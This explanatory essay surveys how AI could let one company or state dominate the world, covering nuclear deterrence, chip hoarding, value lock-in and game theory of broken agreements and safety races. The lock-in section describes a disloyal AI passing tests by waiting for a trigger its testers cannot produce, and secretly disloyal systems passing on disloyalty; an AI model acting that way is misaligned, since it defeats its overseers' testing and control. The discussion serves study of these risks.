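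Forethought describes two steps by which a company could take control. First it would get a monopoly on the best AI, for example by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Then it would have to own more machines, buildings and equipment than everyone else before a rival caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of such capital. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it nine months before a rival caught up would need to double its holdings every month, since nine doublings bring it to $512 trillion. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would have to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. Forethought considered this outcome unlikely, but according to a later note on the page it is more plausible, because AI could be far beyond AGI by the time the company started building.

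A country or a company could also try to claim the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have nearly all the energy in the solar system. If each country claimed a share of these resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them. Its share would rise above 60% only if being first let it claim more, and Forethought leaves open whether being first would allow that.

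### Disarming a nuclear rival

A country with 99% of world output could still lose its largest cities to a nuclear attack in an afternoon. The United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but cannot dictate what Russia does, because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. This example comes from *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It counts against a claim in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that an economy twice the size of a rival's could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Such a lead would probably decide a conventional war. To dominate a nuclear power, the leading country must also remove that power's *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

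The interview covers three ways to prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation: destroying all of its weapons before it can launch them, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building a missile defence that stops whatever it launches. A few failures are enough to ruin the plan. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a missile defence then stops nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 74%, which still leaves about one chance in four of at least one nuclear explosion in the attacker's country. In practice the failures would come in clusters, because a single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

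Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles, and can't keep up. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the cost of the leader's interceptor to $100,000, while the lagging state's missile still costs $1 million. The leader can then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also pay for large fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and for underwater drones to follow the ones they find.

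But going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale forecasts a saving of about tenfold for the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, so the two sides would spend dollar for dollar and the richer one would win. Even a tenfold saving would take more than automating research and administration, which make up roughly half to 70% of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examined. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 70% to 80%. That may be possible, since the prices of parts include a lot of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

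There are also physical reasons for doubt. Submarines are hard to find because sea water is noisy and blocks most signals, and an attacker has to find all of them at the same time. The defender can hide mobile launchers in tunnels, move them at night, surround them with decoys, or shoot down the satellites looking for them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that the weapons rely on old technology and are not connected to any network, so an attacker could not hack them directly, though it might get into the systems that transmit launch orders.

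A state that saw the danger coming would also respond. It could let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically if its leaders are dead. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, in the extreme, it could hide a large stockpile and threaten to wreck the world's climate by detonating it at home, which no missile defence could stop. These measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, but they would also make it very hard for anyone to be sure of disarming the state. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. Pimpale replies that whoever leads in AI could counter each new silo for less than the silo cost to build. This seems true of silos, but it is harder to see how cheap interceptors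 would help against bombs detonated at home.

Deterrence also has limits. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so a nuclear threat would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its territory but could no longer police the world.

The same reasoning probably applies to space. A government that would risk nuclear war to protect its capital might not risk it to stop a rival from building solar collectors around the Sun. The leader might then get most of the accessible universe without disarming anyone, as long as it left the other nuclear powers alone on Earth. Those powers would have to decide early whether the expansion was worth fighting over, while they still had a chance of stopping it.

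### How far ahead one developer could get

All of this requires a lead that is large enough and lasts long enough to be useful. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its military capability rose extremely fast or in one jump. If progress were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep up.

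*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how fast AI might progress once AI does all AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that AI software would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. These figures are informed guesses, since nothing like this has happened before.

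Suppose one developer enters such a period six months before its nearest rival. At three years of progress per year, it is 18 months of ordinary progress ahead when the rival starts. At ten years per year, it is five years ahead. But the rival then speeds up too, and when the leader's progress slows, the gap closes within about six months. The leader's largest advantage therefore lasts months rather than years.

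In a matter of months, a developer may be able to break into a rival's computers or corrupt a government that already runs on AI. It could not put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit in that time, or build an industrial base if electricity generation takes four years to double. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics of rapid change raise the same objection, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A developer that wanted to win by growth or by force would therefore first have to use its temporary lead to hold its rivals back.

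One method is to buy up the chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements after training together had the same effect as increasing computing power more than 30-fold every year. At that rate, having ten times as much computing power as a rival gives a developer an advantage of about eight months of progress, and having twice as much gives it about ten weeks. Hoarding chips would therefore extend a lead considerably but would not make it permanent while the rival could still buy some. It would also give chip suppliers, and the governments they answer to, considerable influence over who wins.

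If most of the ideas that speed up the leader's work are public, its rivals speed up too. A follower that is three years behind at today's pace would need less than four months to make the same progress if the whole field moved ten times as fast. The leader could publish less, but the case of o1 suggests that it would also have to keep quiet about what its systems can do. Selling access to its AI lets competitors train their own models on its outputs, while withholding access means giving up the income that pays for chips. Rivals could also steal the leader's work, and according to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

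The examples of fast copying all come from a time when humans did most of the research and companies published or sold much of what they made. They are good evidence that a lead is hard to keep under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it would be hard to keep for a developer whose AI does the research in secret. That developer would still need chips, electricity and a government that let it operate.

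Governments can act quickly. According to Binder, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because of its hacking abilities. A company visibly on course to own half of the world's industry could expect much harsher intervention. Intervention makes a company less likely to gain control over everyone else, but it may give a few officials control of the same systems. Katzke and Futerman warn that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat other states would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could withstand.

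They also point out that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage is the kind most likely to end in loss of control. A developer that improves its systems gradually has time to test them, but its rivals also have time to catch up. A developer that makes ten years of progress in a few months might leave its rivals far behind while having very little idea what it has built.

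## How one actor's values could be made permanent

An actor that gained control over everyone else would still have to keep it. Hitler's Reich lasted twelve years, though he had said it would last a thousand. Controlling the accessible universe would take far longer than any government has survived. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ruler on Earth who launched a spacecraft there would wait at least five million years to hear that it had arrived.

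In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They examine why past governments didn't last, because those failures are weak evidence about the future if AI could remove their causes.

### Why past regimes did not last

Foreign powers ended some regimes by force. The Nazi regime fell when Germany lost the Second World War, and Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

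Other regimes changed when a leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's. A totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must let those successors learn from abroad or fall behind, and they may stop believing because of what they see there. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology would be one that helped solve the problem of succession, and the most dangerous political trend a move towards world government.

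His claim is consistent with research showing that regimes usually survive a dictator's death, because a regime can outlive its founder and drop his policies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 deaths of rulers in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that they rarely opened the way to a change of regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the ruler left in some other way. After Stalin died, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 38 years, but with much less killing. A ruler who wanted his own values to last, and not just his party's rule, would probably not be satisfied with that.

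Dictators also face threats from the masses and from the elites with whom they share power (Svolik 2012). About two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Ending ageing would do little to protect a dictator from his generals, which may be why an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Replacing the generals with loyal AI systems would probably help him much more.

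New technology can also change values, even if no one seizes power. When people took up farming and began living in larger groups, they probably became more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. An actor could prevent such changes by halting technological progress. Otherwise it would have to last until technological maturity, when no major inventions would be left to change values.

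A regime that dealt with only some of these causes could still fall to the others. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls it "a tall order" to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

### Storing values without error

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they do not assume superintelligence. Given this, they claim that people could store a detailed description of values indefinitely, and that an institution run by AI could pursue those values until something external stopped it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they think it could last for at least millions of years.

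The authors argue only that values could be made permanent, not that anyone will do this or that it would be good. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that its founders could not later change. Permanently fixing bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but people might want to use similar methods to protect basic human rights. The authors are most confident that values could be stored and attacks resisted, and less confident that the goals of AI systems could be kept fixed. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

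Written laws record their writers' values poorly, because later readers cannot ask the writers about unforeseen cases. With AGI, the writers could instead store a mind that later readers could question. It could be an emulation (a working computer copy of a person's brain) or an AI system that had questioned the writers at length about difficult cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution means.

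Cosmic rays and hardware faults occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping on any given day, roughly the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, and the institution wants to keep a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) for a billion years. It stores several copies of every bit, and once a day it resets them all to the majority value. With three copies, an error gets through when two of them flip on the same day. The probability of this is about

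3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)² ≈ 7 × 10^-22

for each bit on each day. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10^11 days, so about two million errors would get through. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the chance of even one error in a billion years falls to about 1 in 10,000.

A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep the data at several sites. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and restored it within a day, the chance that all five would fail together in a billion years would be about 0.04%. Keeping five copies of every bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a lot of storage for all of a civilisation's data, but the institution could limit this to the few files that define its values.

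The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that something keeps replacing worn-out hardware for a billion years. The harder problem is ensuring that whatever does the replacing stays loyal.

### Keeping the AI systems loyal

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and nobody has solved it for advanced AI. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the problem would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world. The institution would need only human-level systems. Because it could forbid all other AI, its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying each one. The systems' values would not have to match its founder's exactly, since a founder might prefer an AI system that mostly shared his values to a long series of human heirs.

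Even a well-aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience changes them. If AI systems are similar, error correction will not be enough to make their values permanent. It keeps data from being corrupted, but accurate data can also change a system's values.

The institution could limit this by resetting its systems often. For routine work, it would regularly return each system to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it would start many fresh copies of the original and brief each one differently, with the arguments in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, it would suspect that something irrelevant was influencing them. It would also be suspicious if a copy that knew less objected to a faithful summary of what a better-informed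 copy wanted. An AI engineer that had to think about a problem for a long time would need approval for every design from supervisors that had spent less time on it.

Voting among copies works well against random changes. If eleven copies each have an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority have drifted is about six in a million. But if all eleven share a flaw in their reasoning and hear the same misleading argument, they will probably go wrong together.

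The institution could also test a system in thousands of simulated crises, but a disloyal system could pass by waiting for a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, along with tools that read a system's internal computations for signs of such a plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI that it understood well enough, though this is a guess about unfinished research.

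### Resisting attack

Once loyal AI systems did every essential job, people could harm the institution only by attacking it. To prevent attacks, the institution could assign a separate AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together may match the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, which is less than 1% of output in a world economy ten times as large as today's. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade.

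Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not yet control. It might not need to control what people said, because opinions could not threaten it if all its essential supporters were loyal machines. MacAskill thinks a ruler could even do without surveillance by designing a population that loved its ruler and so had no wish to rebel. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AI, and whoever makes them will choose their preferences. Parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children too.

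Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Ord puts the natural existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and volcanoes can cause global catastrophes mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. Nuclear-powered machines could survive this because they would not need crops. Aliens could be a more serious problem, since they might already be stronger than the institution when they met it, but the models that Finnveden and colleagues rely on suggest that such a meeting is billions of years away.

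### Becoming permanent in stages

A new ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of losing power in its first ten years. The table shows its chance of surviving for longer periods under different assumptions about how that risk changes afterwards.

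| Risk of losing power after the first decade | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 trillion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% in every decade | 0.6% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 5% in each new period, with each period twice as long as the last | 70% | 42% | 15% |
| As above, but the risk also halves with each new period | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, the regime faces almost all of its danger in the first few decades, so rivals who want to remove it have to act early. People living under the regime in the second row might think it could last forever, but it will probably still fall eventually.

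Even rulers who cared nothing about the distant future would have a reason to start locking in their values. If AI speeds up research and politics, several lifetimes' worth of wars and upheavals could happen within a few years, and a ruler would need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power until old age. MacAskill adds that failing to lock in one's values can seem morally reckless, because a future fascist government might replace them. Fascists would have the same reason to lock in their own values against liberals.

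The same technology could give a ruler both immortality and loyal supporters. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a person might each care about their own happiness and come into conflict with one another. Copies of Stalin would also all want to lead, so he might distrust them as he distrusted his human rivals.

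People might also fix their own values on purpose. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can ever shake his faith. Someone who did this and then lived forever would not need a constitution to preserve his views.

MacAskill thinks some lasting effect of this general kind is fairly likely, a stronger claim than *AGI and Lock-in* makes. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future (how much better or worse it could turn out) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

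### Permanence without a single winner

Values could also become permanent in a world with many powers. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. The first division of the stars would then still affect who owned what long afterward, even after trades and gifts. The powers that were strongest when settlement began would get the most stars if the rule was first come, first served, while the richest bidders would get the most if governments auctioned them.

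In such a world, the first actor to launch could get most of the accessible universe, but a rival that launched a few spacecraft could keep whatever they settled. A rival that valued additional resources less the more it had might be content with that.

A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* thought that if many immortal powers had conflicting values, natural selection would act on them, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is plausible if the powers can still take territory from one another, and Finnveden has accepted that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. It is less plausible if defence is easy and no unclaimed space is left. Selection would also be weaker if AI systems could pursue any goal with equal skill, since a power's values would then have little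 effect on how well it competed.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he points out that firms, cities and nations can live for a very long time but often change their values, and that software never dies but "consistently rots". Firms and nations employ people, who leave and disagree, and an institution staffed by reset copies would have less turnover and disagreement. Software rot is a better objection, because programs often stop working when the systems around them change. An institution could avoid this by halting technological change, but it would have to be sure that nobody else was still making progress.

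Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so he does not think literal permanence is at issue. But a billion years is long enough to settle millions of galaxies, and far longer than anyone would wait for justice. He also fears that a central authority strong enough to stop a group from making its values permanent would be well placed to do the same with its own.

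### If alignment stays unsolved

If nobody solves alignment, no human actor can make its values permanent in this way. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but they think misaligned AI systems would then probably end up ruling the world.

Their reasons for optimism about alignment apply mainly to an actor that has already won. With no competitors, that actor could use AI that is slow and expensive but well understood. An actor still in the race may have to win with AI it barely understands, then rely on that AI to help build trustworthy AI. If the first systems are secretly disloyal, they may pass their disloyalty on to the systems they help build to guard the new constitution.

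### Settlements that cannot ask for advice

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a message from one side to the other and its reply could take 200,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation could spread this far without its values drifting. Each expedition would carry an exact copy of the original values and agreed procedures for settling any differences when two settlements met. A civilisation that wanted only to survive the death of the Sun could stay within a few neighbouring star systems and remain in contact.

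This reply is in some tension with their plan for keeping AI systems loyal. For complex values, they prefer that a central authority interpret the values and other systems follow its rulings. They warn that if parts of the institution interpret the values for themselves, they may come to disagree and then fight. Distant settlements would have to do their own interpreting, at least until rulings arrived. Exact copies and shared procedures would help, but each settlement would still face situations that the others had not seen.

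If a settlement's values drift, it may produce something worthless or even harmful, which matters to an altruist who wants happy lives in every galaxy. A ruler who cares only about his own comfort can ignore the drift as long as nobody comes back to attack him.

### Arguments the founders never foresaw

In an exchange with Finnveden, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The design actually produces something else, but all the civilisation's systems share a flaw that makes them accept the argument. Every copy votes in favour, and the civilisation fills its galaxies with something other than pleasure even though its stored values are intact.

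*AGI and Lock-in* allows that an institution could take the extreme step of banning any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt philosophy. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to recognise all such reasoning. Finnveden replied that an institution could be unreasonably conservative. It could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything that resembled ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai answered that technology raises philosophical questions, such as how to use an invention safely, so an institution might not be able to ban philosophy while still developing technology.

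He also thought that feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only workable method of lock-in would lose 99% of the future's potential value, that loss matters more than the fact that the method works. An altruist who values resources linearly might have to choose between the whole accessible universe under frozen values and half of it with freedom to keep thinking. If freezing loses 99% of the value and free thought loses none, the half is worth fifty times as much.

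A civilisation that kept thinking could still go wrong, and Finnveden accepted that the reliability of its thinking is an open question. His best guess was that a competent civilisation with plenty of time and an open mind would usually get things right. In that case, it could make its security arrangements permanent and leave its moral views open to change. If actors who start with very different moral views would reach the same conclusions through reflection, it would also matter less which of them won, as long as the winner kept reflecting.

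### No punishment and no correction

A ruler who expects to lose power has a selfish reason to keep some promises, because the people he cheated may later judge him. Permanent control removes that reason and means nobody outside can correct his mistakes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that trying to fix today's best guesses in place forever risks locking in errors we can't yet see.

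A winner could make its rule permanent and remain free to change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that resist every influence except the decisions of certain people, and the winner could be one of those people. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or later give up power, but he thinks both are unlikely, partly because a dictator never has to face an opposing argument. Keeping this freedom would also make the winner easier to overthrow, because anyone who could later deceive or coerce it could control the AI systems that obey its decisions.

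The winner would face the same trade-off in space. MacAskill suggests that spacecraft could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. On Ord's figures, a signal sent a billion years from now could still reach most of the galaxies now within reach, so the winner would have a very long time to change its mind. But it would have to leave its settlements willing to obey new orders, which anyone who later seized the transmitter could also send.

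## When breaking an agreement pays

When rivals must go on dealing with one another, fear of punishment is often enough to make selfish parties keep their word. A winner that nobody can remove has no punishment to fear.

### Agreements that rivals can punish

Suppose two developers agree to limit how fast they train new AI systems, and every few months each chooses whether to comply. A developer's payoff for one round is one of four amounts:

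- T (temptation) if it defects while the other complies
- R (reward) if both comply
- P (punishment) if both defect
- S (the "sucker's payoff") if it complies while the other defects

When T > R > P > S, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a single round, each developer does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer R to P.

With many rounds, each developer can threaten to defect forever once the other has defected. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, from 0 to 1. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). So cooperation holds if

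δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For example, if T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, δ must be at least ½.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies this condition to AI developers and assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80% of the time. Cheating is more attractive when it might go unnoticed. If the other side discovers a defection with probability q in each round, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)).

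With the same payoffs and an audit in every round, δ must be at least 0.56. If auditors come in only one round out of ten, q falls to 0.08 and δ must be at least 0.93. Young also gives the condition δ(R − P) ≥ T − R, which is correct if the punishment lasts a single round. In the example, this would require δ to be 1, so one round of punishment would not deter anyone who valued the future even slightly less than the present.

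The discount factor must also include the chance of another round. Suppose a patient developer would value the next round at 0.95 of this one, but thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody's breakthrough will end the dealings first. Its effective discount factor is 0.475, below ½, so it defects. An agreement can therefore collapse before anyone is able to win, because the parties think the end is close. If everyone knows which round will be the last, both sides will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. Neither side then has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

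### A defection that ends the game

The prospect of future rounds deters defection only if the victim can retaliate. If a defection gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, that actor gets the temptation payoff (T) in every later round and never has to accept the payoff for mutual defection (P). Since T is greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), an actor certain of success would do better by defecting, however patient it was.

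If the attempt might fail, what matters is the probability of success, p. Let P now stand for what the actor gets after a failed attempt. Defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P on average, so the actor defects if

p > (R − P)/(T − P).

In Forethought's example, an equal split gives each country 5,000 units, victory gives 10,000 and defeat leaves 1. An actor with linear value defects once its chance of success passes (5,000 − 1)/(10,000 − 1), or about 50%. For an actor with logarithmic value, the equal split is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, victory is worth 4 and defeat is worth 0, so it defects only when its chance of success is above about 92.5%.

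Now suppose that winning carries a 10% risk of loss of control, which would leave the winner with 1 unit, and that cooperating would avoid this risk. An actor with a chance p of beating its rival then has only a 0.9p chance of getting the prize.

| Value of r units | Defects if its chance of beating the rival is above | With a 10% risk of loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r (linear) | 50% | 56% |
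| √r | 70% | 78% |
| log r | 92.5% | never |
| r/(r + 10) (bounded) | 99.9% | never |

The logarithmic actor never defects in the last column because even a certain victory gives it only a 90% chance of the prize, and it needs 92.5%. Any risk above 7.5% would deter it. The linear actor would still defect unless the risk exceeded 50%.

These results depend on cooperation being safer. If the two sides shared a project that had a 5% risk of loss of control, the logarithmic actor would again defect at a 97.6% chance of success. A developer convinced that its engineers are more careful than its rival's may even think that defecting reduces the risk. The actor also relies on its own estimates, and a founder who has spent years telling investors that the company will win is likely to overestimate p.

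A milder punishment for failure makes defection more attractive. If the defeated side kept 100 units instead of 1, the actor with logarithmic utility would defect once its chance of winning passed 85%, rather than 92.5%.

### How a growing lead undoes a fair deal

Suppose two countries that value resources logarithmically agree to the equal split when each has an even chance of winning. Each gets 5,000 units, though it would have accepted 100. If one country then pulls ahead until its chance of winning is 95%, it would rather fight than keep the agreement.

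Both sides could still benefit from a new agreement. The leader's certainty equivalent is now about 6,300 units, while the follower would accept anything above 1.6. But if the leader's chance rises to 99.9%, it will want more than 9,900. Between two countries with linear value, the first deal fails almost as soon as either gains a lead. The follower can foresee this when it signs, so it has little reason to rely on the 5,000 units it is due under the treaty.

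This is the commitment problem. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the absence of anything to stop states from fighting is not enough to explain why they fight. War is destructive, so we also have to explain why the two sides did not agree on something better for both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes this precise. If a war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and one state wins everything that remains with probability p, that state gets p(1 − d) on average and its opponent gets (1 − p)(1 − d), for a total of 1 − d. If they avoid war, they have d more to divide. With even odds and a war that destroys a tenth, each expects 45% from fighting, so any split that gives both more than 45% is better for both.

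Powell finds that such a bargain exists even when the thing in dispute is indivisible or when striking first brings a large advantage. The states fight because they can't commit to the bargain, and the danger is greatest when the balance of power shifts quickly and by a large amount. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift.

### Why the likely loser may strike first

Suppose the follower has an even chance of winning a war today but will have only a 5% chance next year. Both countries have linear value, the prize is 10,000 units and war destroys a tenth of it. Fighting now is worth 4,500 units to the follower on average. The leader could offer it 4,600, and both would be better off than in a war. But next year the follower could expect only 450 units from fighting, so the leader could cut the follower's share to 450 and the follower would have to accept. If the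 leader can't commit to giving it 4,600 next year, the follower does better to attack now.

The leader could try to pay in advance, but in Forethought's example each country has only 10 units today, and almost all of the prize lies in the future. Even if the leader handed over everything it owned, it would still be thousands of units short. The size of the accessible universe therefore makes the commitment problem worse.

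A follower with logarithmic value would also rather fight now than trust the leader, but it would settle for much less if somebody could guarantee it: about 95 units, which is less than 1% of the prize.

Some payments would also change who wins. If the leader paid in advanced computer chips, for example, the follower could use them to catch up and then demand more. According to Powell, Fearon treats bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as a kind of commitment problem, and the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 is an example.

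Powell distinguishes preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, from pre-emptive attack, which exploits an advantage in striking first. An attack on a rival's unfinished AI project could be both. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

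Katzke and Futerman describe how such an attack might look. The follower could hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, hoping that the leader would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear attack might be more likely for that reason. The follower would have to act before the leader finished its project, since a decisive advantage would make resistance useless. Spies who steal the leader's work help its rivals keep up, but stopping them would give those rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is fairly weak evidence about real governments, because players in an exercise about a race to superintelligence already believe that the race matters.

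Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly. A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

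The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead, because the abilities of an AI system are harder to measure than missiles and aircraft are to count. If two countries with linear value each think they have a 60% chance of winning, together they will demand about 12,000 units when there are only 10,000. They could in principle resolve this disagreement by learning the truth, but the commitment problem remains even when both sides know everything.

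### Racing at the expense of safety

A developer can also break an agreement quietly, by skipping safety work it promised to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety work competing teams would skip.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

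The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now it takes an extra risk ε when it does. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

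s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With two bitter enemies and μ = 1, s is ½ and the world faces an even chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can just beat it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore hold off the challenge only if its own safety is no higher than

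s = Δ/e.

A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy will choose s = 0.1 and cause a disaster nine times out of ten. It will choose complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as e.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability and sets its safety at c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take large risks, but the winner is weak only if all the other teams are weaker. The table applies the formulas with μ = 2, so capability can make up to twice as much difference as dropping every precaution.

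| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

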